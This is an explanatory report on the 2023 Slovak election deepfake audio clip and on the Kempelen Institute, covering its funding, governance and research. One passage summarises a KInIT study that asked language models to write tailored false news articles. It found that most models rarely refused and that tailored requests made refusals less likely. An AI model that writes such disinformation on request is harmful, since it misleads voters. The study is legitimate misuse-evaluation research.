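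This sequence is consistent with either a coordinated campaign or a local creator using a familiar theme. A survey by the Central European Digital Media Observatory had found that up to 54% of Slovak voters feared election fraud, and Smer and the far-right party Republika had both campaigned on the subject. Milo said in 2023 that his centre could not prove a connection with the SVR statement. By February 2024 he was telling CNN that he believed the clip was part of a Russian influence campaign, but his stated reasons were still the timing and the politicians who had posted it early. Janis Sarts, the director of a NATO-accredited research centre on strategic communications, told CNN that there was no known evidence that the clip came from Russia. Pro-Kremlin politicians did spread the clip, but the claim that Russia made it is an inference.

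Tódová filed a criminal complaint for defamation and harm to the rights of others, according to IPI's *Deepfake audio of Denník N journalist offers worrying example of AI abuse*. On 9 January 2024, a prosecutor refused to open an investigation because, as Tódová put it, there was no recognisable crime. The refusal was apparently not final. A March 2024 update to Women Press Freedom's *Deepfake Audio Clip Aims to Manipulate Voters and Discredit Journalist Monika Tódová* (2023) reported that a prosecutor was investigating and that Tódová had testified on 6 March. Any later outcome is unconfirmed.

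### The polls and the result

Smer won 22.94% of the vote and 42 of the 150 seats, and PS won 17.96% and 32 seats. bne IntelliNews' *Progressive Slovakia looks best placed to form coalition in final opinion polls* (2023) shows PS ahead in one of three final polls and Smer narrowly ahead in the other two, although commentators abroad often wrote that Šimečka had been ahead until the clip appeared. The Slovak Spectator's *Liberals top one of the last polls before the election* reports the poll with PS in front, which was by the agency NMS. *Slovak Smer party's lead shrinks as rival PS jumps before Sept 30* gives the Ipsos figures, and TASR's *Polls* (2023) gives those from Focus. All three agencies finished their interviews before the clip existed.

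| Poll or result | Dates (2023) | Smer | PS | PS lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMS | 21–24 September | 19.4% | 19.7% | +0.3 |
| Ipsos | 22–25 September | 20.6% | 19.8% | −0.8 |
| Focus | 22–26 September | 18.0% | 16.6% | −1.4 |
| Focus exit poll | 30 September | 21.9% | 23.5% | +1.6 |
| Median exit poll | 30 September | 19.1% | 20.0% | +0.9 |
| Official result | 30 September | 22.9% | 18.0% | −5.0 |

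The Ipsos poll of 1,000 respondents had a margin of error of about 2.5 points for each party, so the race was close to a tie. Deloy (2023), in *Robert Fico's Direction-Social Democracy (Smer-SD) leads the general elections in Slovakia*, wrote that the polls had forecast the outcome, though the margin was larger than expected.

The exit polls put PS first, which probably explains much of the surprise on election night, but they cannot show that the clip changed votes. Exit poll respondents have already voted, so their answers reflect any effect the clip had. The difference between the exit polls and the count must therefore come from the polling itself, for example because Smer voters were less willing to take part.

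The polls from before the clip are more useful. On average they gave PS 18.7% and Smer 19.3%. PS finished 0.7 points below its average, or about 22,000 votes, which is well within normal polling error, while Smer finished 3.6 points above its average. If the clip had driven large numbers of voters away from PS, the party should have fallen further below its average. The clip could still have mobilised people for Smer. Kundra reported that 30% of voters were undecided a week before it began to circulate, so there were many left to persuade. Such an effect cannot be separated in the polls from other late movements or from a consistent undercount of Smer.

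### Votes, views and seats

Smer received 681,017 votes and PS 533,136, a gap of 147,881. Each voter who switches from PS to Smer changes the gap by two, so the clip would have had to make at least 73,941 people switch to keep PS from finishing first. If it only persuaded PS supporters to stay at home, it would have had to persuade at least 147,882 of them.

The audio had about 143,000 measured views on Telegram, Facebook and Instagram. Even if every view came from a different voter, and those voters' preferences matched the average of the final polls, only about 26,700 of them would have been PS supporters, far fewer than the 73,941 needed.

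Milo's estimate makes the claim more plausible, but still not likely. Half a million typical voters would have included about 93,500 PS supporters, and roughly four in five of them would have had to switch to Smer within two days. The clip could also have swayed undecided voters or people who had not planned to vote, which would lower that share. But there is no evidence of an effect as large as the one still required.

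President Zuzana Čaputová had said she would give the leader of the largest party the first chance to form a government, but that leader would still need 76 seats for a majority. Neither Fico nor Šimečka had a realistic majority without Hlas, a party that had split from Smer. Fico reached 79 seats with Hlas and the nationalist SNS. PS could have reached 82 with Hlas, the Christian Democrats (KDH) and the liberal SaS. Hlas's leader, Peter Pellegrini, chose Fico.

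The result was also closer than the gap between the two largest parties suggests. SNS passed the 5% threshold for entering parliament by only about 18,600 votes. Without it, Smer and Hlas would have had about 73 seats once the SNS seats were redistributed, three short of a majority. KDH was unlikely to replace SNS, because it had promised not to ally with Smer, as OSW (2023), a Polish research institute, noted. So if the clip pushed voters towards SNS, a much smaller effect could in principle have changed the government. The polls don't support this either, since SNS had 6.4% in the last Focus poll before the clip and won 5.6%.

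### The debate about its effect

In *Beyond the deepfake hype*, De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) make the best-known argument against the claim that a deepfake swung the election. They maintain that foreign coverage credited the clip with a victory that had older causes. Websites and social media accounts had spread pro-Kremlin stories in Slovakia since at least 2010. Before the election, only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government, more than half believed false stories about election manipulation, and almost four in five saw Russia as a traditional Slavic brother. They also argue that Šimečka appeared to lead in the exit polls because distrustful Fico supporters were reluctant to answer pollsters.

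De Nadal and Jančárik emphasize the role of politicians. Fico said nothing about the clip, but other prominent figures shared it, and Slovak politicians had long spread disinformation under their own names. De Nadal and Jančárik see a risk that politicians will present a fake as genuine and claim to believe it, the opposite of the usual worry that liars will dismiss real recordings as fake.

De Nadal and Jančárik's article is a commentary and doesn't measure the effect of the clip or of the other causes. Low trust may have made people more ready to believe the clip, but it may also mean that most of those who believed it had already decided against PS, in which case the clip probably changed few votes. They accept that the clip may have mattered but object to treating it as the explanation.

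They also point out that private messaging hides how far such material travels, which is the main difficulty for anyone who thinks the clip's reach was small. Milo told Kundra that his centre had caught "just the tip of the iceberg" because it could not see into closed groups. This is a good reason to treat 143,000 views as a minimum, but it does not show that the hidden audience was open to persuasion. The clip reportedly circulated widely in pro-Fico Telegram channels, whose members were already unlikely to vote for PS. However, Tódová heard from friends whose university-educated colleagues had believed it, so the audience was not limited to committed supporters of Fico.

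Later research has not estimated the clip's effect on the result. Afifi, in *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, asserts that such material played a key role in mobilising disenchanted voters, but calls the analysis "speculative and hypothetical" for lack of data. *A Narrow Path to Victory* (Haughton, Cutts and Rybář, 2025) studies Smer's win as a political comeback. A credible estimate would have needed a survey of who heard the clip and how they had planned to vote beforehand, which is very hard to reconstruct years later. Šimečka told CNN that nobody could know whether the clip had changed the outcome, but that it "probably had some effect".

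### Labelling duties and the next election

Article 50 of the AI Act would now cover part of such a case. Companies that provide systems for generating audio, images, video or text must make sure the output carries a machine-readable mark. The grace period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026, according to Teraz.sk's *AI Act zakazuje aplikácie na falošné intímne zábery bez súhlasu* (2026). Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must tell the audience that it is artificial by the time they first see or hear it. The Act's definition of a deepfake includes audio, which Meta's old policy did not cover.

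A party or a hired agency that made the Šimečka clip today would have to label it. A private person might not, because the duty does not cover personal, non-professional activity. Harabin and Marček would probably have no duty either if they only passed on a finished file. An anonymous maker could ignore the rule, since an authority cannot fine someone it cannot identify, and MIRRI will not begin supervising the Act before January 2027. Machine-readable marks offer some protection against anonymous makers, but they can avoid the marks with a modified open model or remove them by re-recording the sound. The Act's new ban on AI-made intimate images, described in the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), does not cover political fakes.

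Platform rules may matter more because they do not depend on finding the person who made a fake. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the largest services must assess and reduce risks to elections, and marking deepfakes is one of the possible measures the law lists. Meta announced in April 2024 that it would label AI-generated audio as well as video. Slovakia's capacity to respond is less certain because Fico's government removed Milo from the hybrid threats centre after the election.

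No change to Slovak criminal or electoral law aimed at deepfakes has been confirmed ahead of the next regular parliamentary election, due in 2027. Electoral silence still applied at the 2024 presidential election, and its limits remain in dispute. In March 2025 prosecutors were contesting a decision about whether the interior minister had broken it, according to TASR's *Prosecutor Appeals in Case of Sutaj Estok's Alleged Election Interference*. They objected to how officials had interpreted the legal definition of an election campaign. That definition also affects how much a minister or the police may say about a fake during the 48-hour silence.

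## The Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies

KInIT is a private, non-profit research institute in Bratislava with the equivalent of about 97 full-time staff. Its researchers work on false information online, language technology, energy use, information security and the ethics of AI. The institute is named after Wolfgang von Kempelen, an eighteenth-century inventor from Bratislava who built a speaking machine.

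### Founding

Four companies founded the institute: the security software maker ESET, the biometrics company Innovatrics, the bank Tatra banka and the public relations agency Seesame. It entered the official register on 9 September 2020, according to *Verifikačný dokument* (2023), a filing by the law firm Jakubek & Partners on who controls the institute. Professor Mária Bieliková is its director general.

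KInIT's leaders explained their reasons in a 2022 article, *Kempelenov inštitút ako urýchľovač inovácií výskumného ekosystému*. They wrote that up to 60% of the top tenth of school-leavers in mathematics were studying abroad, and that most talented Slovaks who left did not return. Slovakia spent 0.9% of its GDP on research, less than half the Czech share, and had no independent institute where private money funded basic research. After years of working with companies, the team had come to doubt that Slovak universities were flexible enough for closer cooperation.

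KInIT's closest model was the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), which later became a partner. DFKI described another weakness that KInIT was meant to address: Slovakia ranked near the bottom of the EU in both participation in EU research programmes and funding won from them.

### Funding

The institute began almost entirely on donations and now gets most of its income from grants, as KInIT's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows.

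| Share of income | Basic funding, mainly company donations | Grants | Work for industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 91.6% | 0.6% | 7.8% |
| 2022 | 75.8% | 11.8% | 12.4% |
| 2023 | 49.2% | 33.8% | 17.0% |
| 2024 | 40.5% | 41.2% | 18.3% |
| 2025 | 24.4% | 58.7% | 16.9% |

KInIT reports these shares without a total in euros, so the table does not show whether donors now give less. The institute has grown from 24 full-time equivalents to almost 97, so even steady donations would have shrunk as a share. The largest donors in 2025 were ESET, Tatra banka, Innovatrics, Seesame and the software company Softec. KInIT counts 16 corporate supporters in one part of the report and 11 in another.

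The industry column includes some public money because it covers services that KInIT provides through Hopero, the European Digital Innovation Hub it coordinates, and the EU pays part of the cost of these services for small firms. Hopero accounted for most of the 39 trial projects and expert consultations in 2025, while only six collaborations with companies were long-term. The European Commission's warning about funding for Slovakia's hubs after May 2026 therefore affects KInIT directly.

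Two EU projects were meant to build up the institute itself. DisAI, which KInIT completed in 2025, partnered it with DFKI, the University of Copenhagen and the Greek research centre CERTH to strengthen its research on language technology and disinformation. Its successor, lorAI, is to create a centre of excellence in "low-resource AI", which works with little data, few labelled examples or limited computing power. Slovak is a low-resource language. According to *Establishing a Centre of Excellence for low-resource AI in Slovakia*, the project's entry in the EU database CORDIS, the centre will apply these methods to language and energy use.

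Slovakia will receive €10.9 million from the EU for lorAI over six years, and the education ministry will provide the required co-financing, according to KInIT's *lorAI*. The EU money averages about €1.8 million a year. KInIT's leaders noted in 2022 that the Bulgarian government had promised $100 million over ten years to INSAIT, a new AI institute in Sofia. The Slovak state's direct support for KInIT in 2021 was a one-off payment worth about 7% of the institute's resources.

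The institute has done well at winning EU money. In 2025 it had 14 international projects under way, nine of them funded by Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. Its effect on the brain drain is harder to judge, because it has not published how many people returned or stayed as a result of its work. It employs young researchers in Bratislava (average age 33) and keeps in touch with Slovak AI specialists abroad, but its doctoral students take their degrees at Brno University of Technology, in Czechia.

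### What donors can decide

The founding companies have power over the institute's direction because, as permanent members, they elect its seven-member board. The board approves plans, changes the statutes and chooses the director general. Staff must hold at least a fifth of the seats. KInIT currently lists four company executives on the board, from ESET, Tatra banka, Innovatrics and Softec, and three of its own researchers, so the executives can outvote the staff if they act together.

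In August 2023 no single company had a majority of votes at the institute's members' meeting, which approves the accounts. Each founder had 23% of the votes, and two ordinary members had 4% each. Members own no shares in the institute and cannot take profits, which it must spend on its own work. The rules that Jakubek & Partners describe concern plans and management, and none lets a donor approve or block a particular study. The Slovak Academy of Sciences has since joined as an associated member, according to KInIT's *Annual Report 2024* (2026).

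### From YouTube to TikTok

KInIT audits social media platforms to try to work out how they recommend videos. The researchers don't have access to a platform's code, so they create scripted accounts, often called sockpuppets, give each one a fixed set of interests and record what the platform shows it.

An early example, *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues, 2021), tested in March 2021 whether people can get out of a "filter bubble" of misinformation. The researchers had accounts watch 40 videos promoting a conspiracy theory and then 40 debunking it. They ran this ten times for each of five topics and labelled the recommended videos by hand. For conspiracy theories about the attacks of 11 September 2001, the share of promoting videos among the top ten recommendations rose from 14% to 43%, then fell to 13% after the debunking videos. For vaccines,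 the share rose from 2% to 13%. For the other three topics, the recommendations did not get significantly worse.

The most detailed recent audit is by Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*. They asked whether TikTok gradually steers users towards divisive topics, or towards one side of them. They used 68 accounts and four such topics: the flat-earth theory, vaccination, climate change and US politics. Cooking served as a neutral comparison. The audit worked as follows:

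1. The researchers gave each account a topic and usually one side of it, such as opposing vaccines, and connected it through a server in the United States.
2. The account searched TikTok for matching phrases. It watched 25 suitable videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them, then waited a day.
3. It then opened TikTok's "For You" feed for up to an hour a day, for 15 days in most cases. Software transcribed the speech in each video, and a language model, GPT-4.1, judged the topic and stance from the transcript and description.
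4. The account watched, liked and bookmarked videos that matched its interests, and skipped the rest after a second or two.
5. The researchers counted the videos on each topic and side in half-hour blocks and looked for changes over time.

In the main test, 32 accounts, eight for each of four divisive topics, started with only their topic but also watched any cooking videos they came across. In total, the climate change accounts saw six videos on their topic, the vaccine accounts saw 126, the flat earth accounts saw 735, and the US politics accounts saw 5,117. Cooking gradually took over the feeds for the first three topics, but politics stayed dominant in the fourth.

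Pecher and colleagues interpret this as TikTok suppressing topics prone to misinformation. They note that vaccine hashtags are about as popular as political ones, so popularity alone cannot explain the gap. But the accounts had liked every cooking video they were shown, which partly caused the change. The flat-earth result also fits the interpretation poorly. Accounts seeking debunking videos saw only about eight videos on the subject each, so accounts posing as believers received nearly all of the 735.

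Accounts interested in one side of US politics mostly received more of that side. Four other accounts that liked both sides equally got mostly videos opposing the right. On a scale from −1 (all opposing) to +1 (all supporting), their feeds moved from about −0.7 to −0.8, or from roughly 85% to 90% opposing. Earlier studies had instead found a push to the right. Four accounts over nine days in January 2026 are too small a sample to be conclusive, and Pecher and colleagues accept that events in the United States at the time may explain the result.

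Such findings also go out of date quickly. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) spent about nine person-months repeating audits that were more than three years old. In one of the original studies, following an account influenced the algorithm most, but in the new tests, how long a user watched had the most influence. Measuring the results differently could reverse the conclusions. The researchers also found that the follow button did not seem to work on TikTok's website, even for ordinary users, and that some of the scripted accounts' likes might not be affecting the algorithm. The 2026 audits also used the website, so they may not reflect what people see in the app.

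### Advertising to minors

A second TikTok audit, from December 2025, tested the Digital Services Act's ban on platforms showing minors advertisements based on profiling. The Act defines an advertisement as something the platform is paid to promote, so a video for which a company pays an influencer directly falls outside the definition.

Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, paired accounts aged 16 or 17 with accounts aged 20 or 21 that had the same interest (beauty, fitness or gaming). All six accounts appeared to be in Germany. Over ten days they received 7,095 videos, and an AI model classified 1,346 of these as advertising.

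TikTok appeared to follow the letter of the law. The fitness account posing as an adult saw 301 formal advertisements, and the one posing as a minor saw none. But minors' accounts still saw influencer and brand videos that matched their interests. The beauty account posing as a 16-year-old saw 148 of these videos, of which 136 (91.9%) were about beauty. For the other two minors' accounts, the share was 5 out of 89 (5.6%). Solarova and colleagues call the difference, 86.3 percentage points, the "profiling effect". It was similar for the other two interests, but only 10 to 16 points for adults' formal advertisements. Creators had left most of the influencer and brand videos unlabelled.

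This is good evidence of a gap in the law, but weaker evidence that TikTok targets minors specifically. The adult accounts had effects of 60 to 87 points for the same kind of video. The accounts had also liked videos on their topic whether or not the videos were advertising, so the algorithm may just have been matching topics. The study used only one minor's account per interest, and the researchers dropped a fourth pair, interested in politics, because its videos were too hard to classify. Solarova and colleagues want EU law to define advertising by its commercial purpose and to make platforms find and correct missing labels.

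### Machine-written text and fact-checks

In much of their language research, KInIT's researchers try to make tools built for English work in smaller languages. In *CEAID*, Macko and Kopal (2025) compared methods for detecting AI-written text in seven Central European languages, using news articles and social media posts. They trained detectors on different combinations of Croatian, Czech, German, Hungarian and Polish. Slovak had too few social media samples for training, so they tested whether detectors trained on other languages could detect AI-written text in Slovak.

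Detectors trained on Czech and German could also identify machine-written text in Slovak, scoring 0.973 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is the probability that a detector rates a random machine-written text as more likely to be machine-written than a random human one. Detectors trained only on Hungarian, which is unrelated to Slovak, scored 0.934.

These scores are less reassuring in practice. The AI texts came from models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which are several generations old. The test also used equal numbers of human and machine texts, an even split that is unlikely among real posts. If 100 posts in 10,000 were machine-written, a detector that caught them all but wrongly flagged 5% of the human ones would flag 595 posts, and 495 of those, about five in six, would be human-written.

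Earlier KInIT research had shown how easily language models could produce such text. For *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation* (2024), Zugecova, Macko and colleagues asked six models for false news articles in English, many of them tailored to groups such as students or rural residents. One model, Google's Gemma 2, refused about two-thirds of the time, while the others rarely or almost never did. Asking for a tailored article made refusals less likely. Those models are now outdated, and the study did not test whether the articles would persuade anyone.

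KInIT also helps fact-checkers avoid repeating each other's work. When a claim appears in Slovak, someone may already have checked it in Polish or English. A 2025 study summarised in KInIT's annual report tested ways of finding such matches across 47 languages, and having a language model re-rank the search results worked best. Other KInIT researchers found that a small specialised model often needs only about 100 labelled examples to match a large general one at sorting text, though the number is two or three times higher once they allow for variation between training runs. This is encouraging for Slovak, but the figures are averages over eight tasks, and some tasks needed far more examples.

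### Relevance to faked audio

None of these studies offers a way to tell whether a voice is real. The TikTok audit transcribed speech only to identify a video's topic and stance. A text detector given the transcript of the Šimečka clip could at most indicate whether AI had written the script, not whether it had cloned the voices. KInIT lists no work on faked speech in its report for 2025.

Fact-check matching comes closest to being useful. After AFP published its verdict on the clip, such a tool could have linked later posts of the transcript to that verdict, including posts in other languages. It could not have helped in the first hours, when there was no verdict to link to. Audits of recommendations would have shown little about how the clip spread, since it spread mostly through people resharing it from personal Facebook profiles.

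### Policy advice

KInIT's clearest role in Slovak policy is advising the Council for Media Services, the regulator that asked platforms to act on the clip in 2023. In 2025 its specialists reviewed the council's proposed method for deciding which online platforms need the closest oversight. They also held three full-day workshops on the Digital Services Act and AI regulation for the council's members and staff. The institute did this work through Hopero, which also advised the education ministry and the cities of Bratislava and Nitra.

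KInIT and CERAI, the state's expert commission on AI ethics, organised the 2025 AI Awards for companies that develop or use AI responsibly. It is unconfirmed whether KInIT staff sit on the commission or whether the institute commented on either draft of the AI law. The institute also has indirect influence through the press, where its experts appeared 159 times in 2025.

KInIT's ties to companies matter more for its advice on AI regulation than for its audits of TikTok, which is not among its main donors. Innovatrics, whose chief executive sits on KInIT's board, sells biometric technology, and the AI Act treats several uses of biometrics as high-risk. This is a reason for KInIT to publish whatever it submits on the AI law and to name the donors with a stake in the outcome, though it does not show that Innovatrics has influenced any advice.
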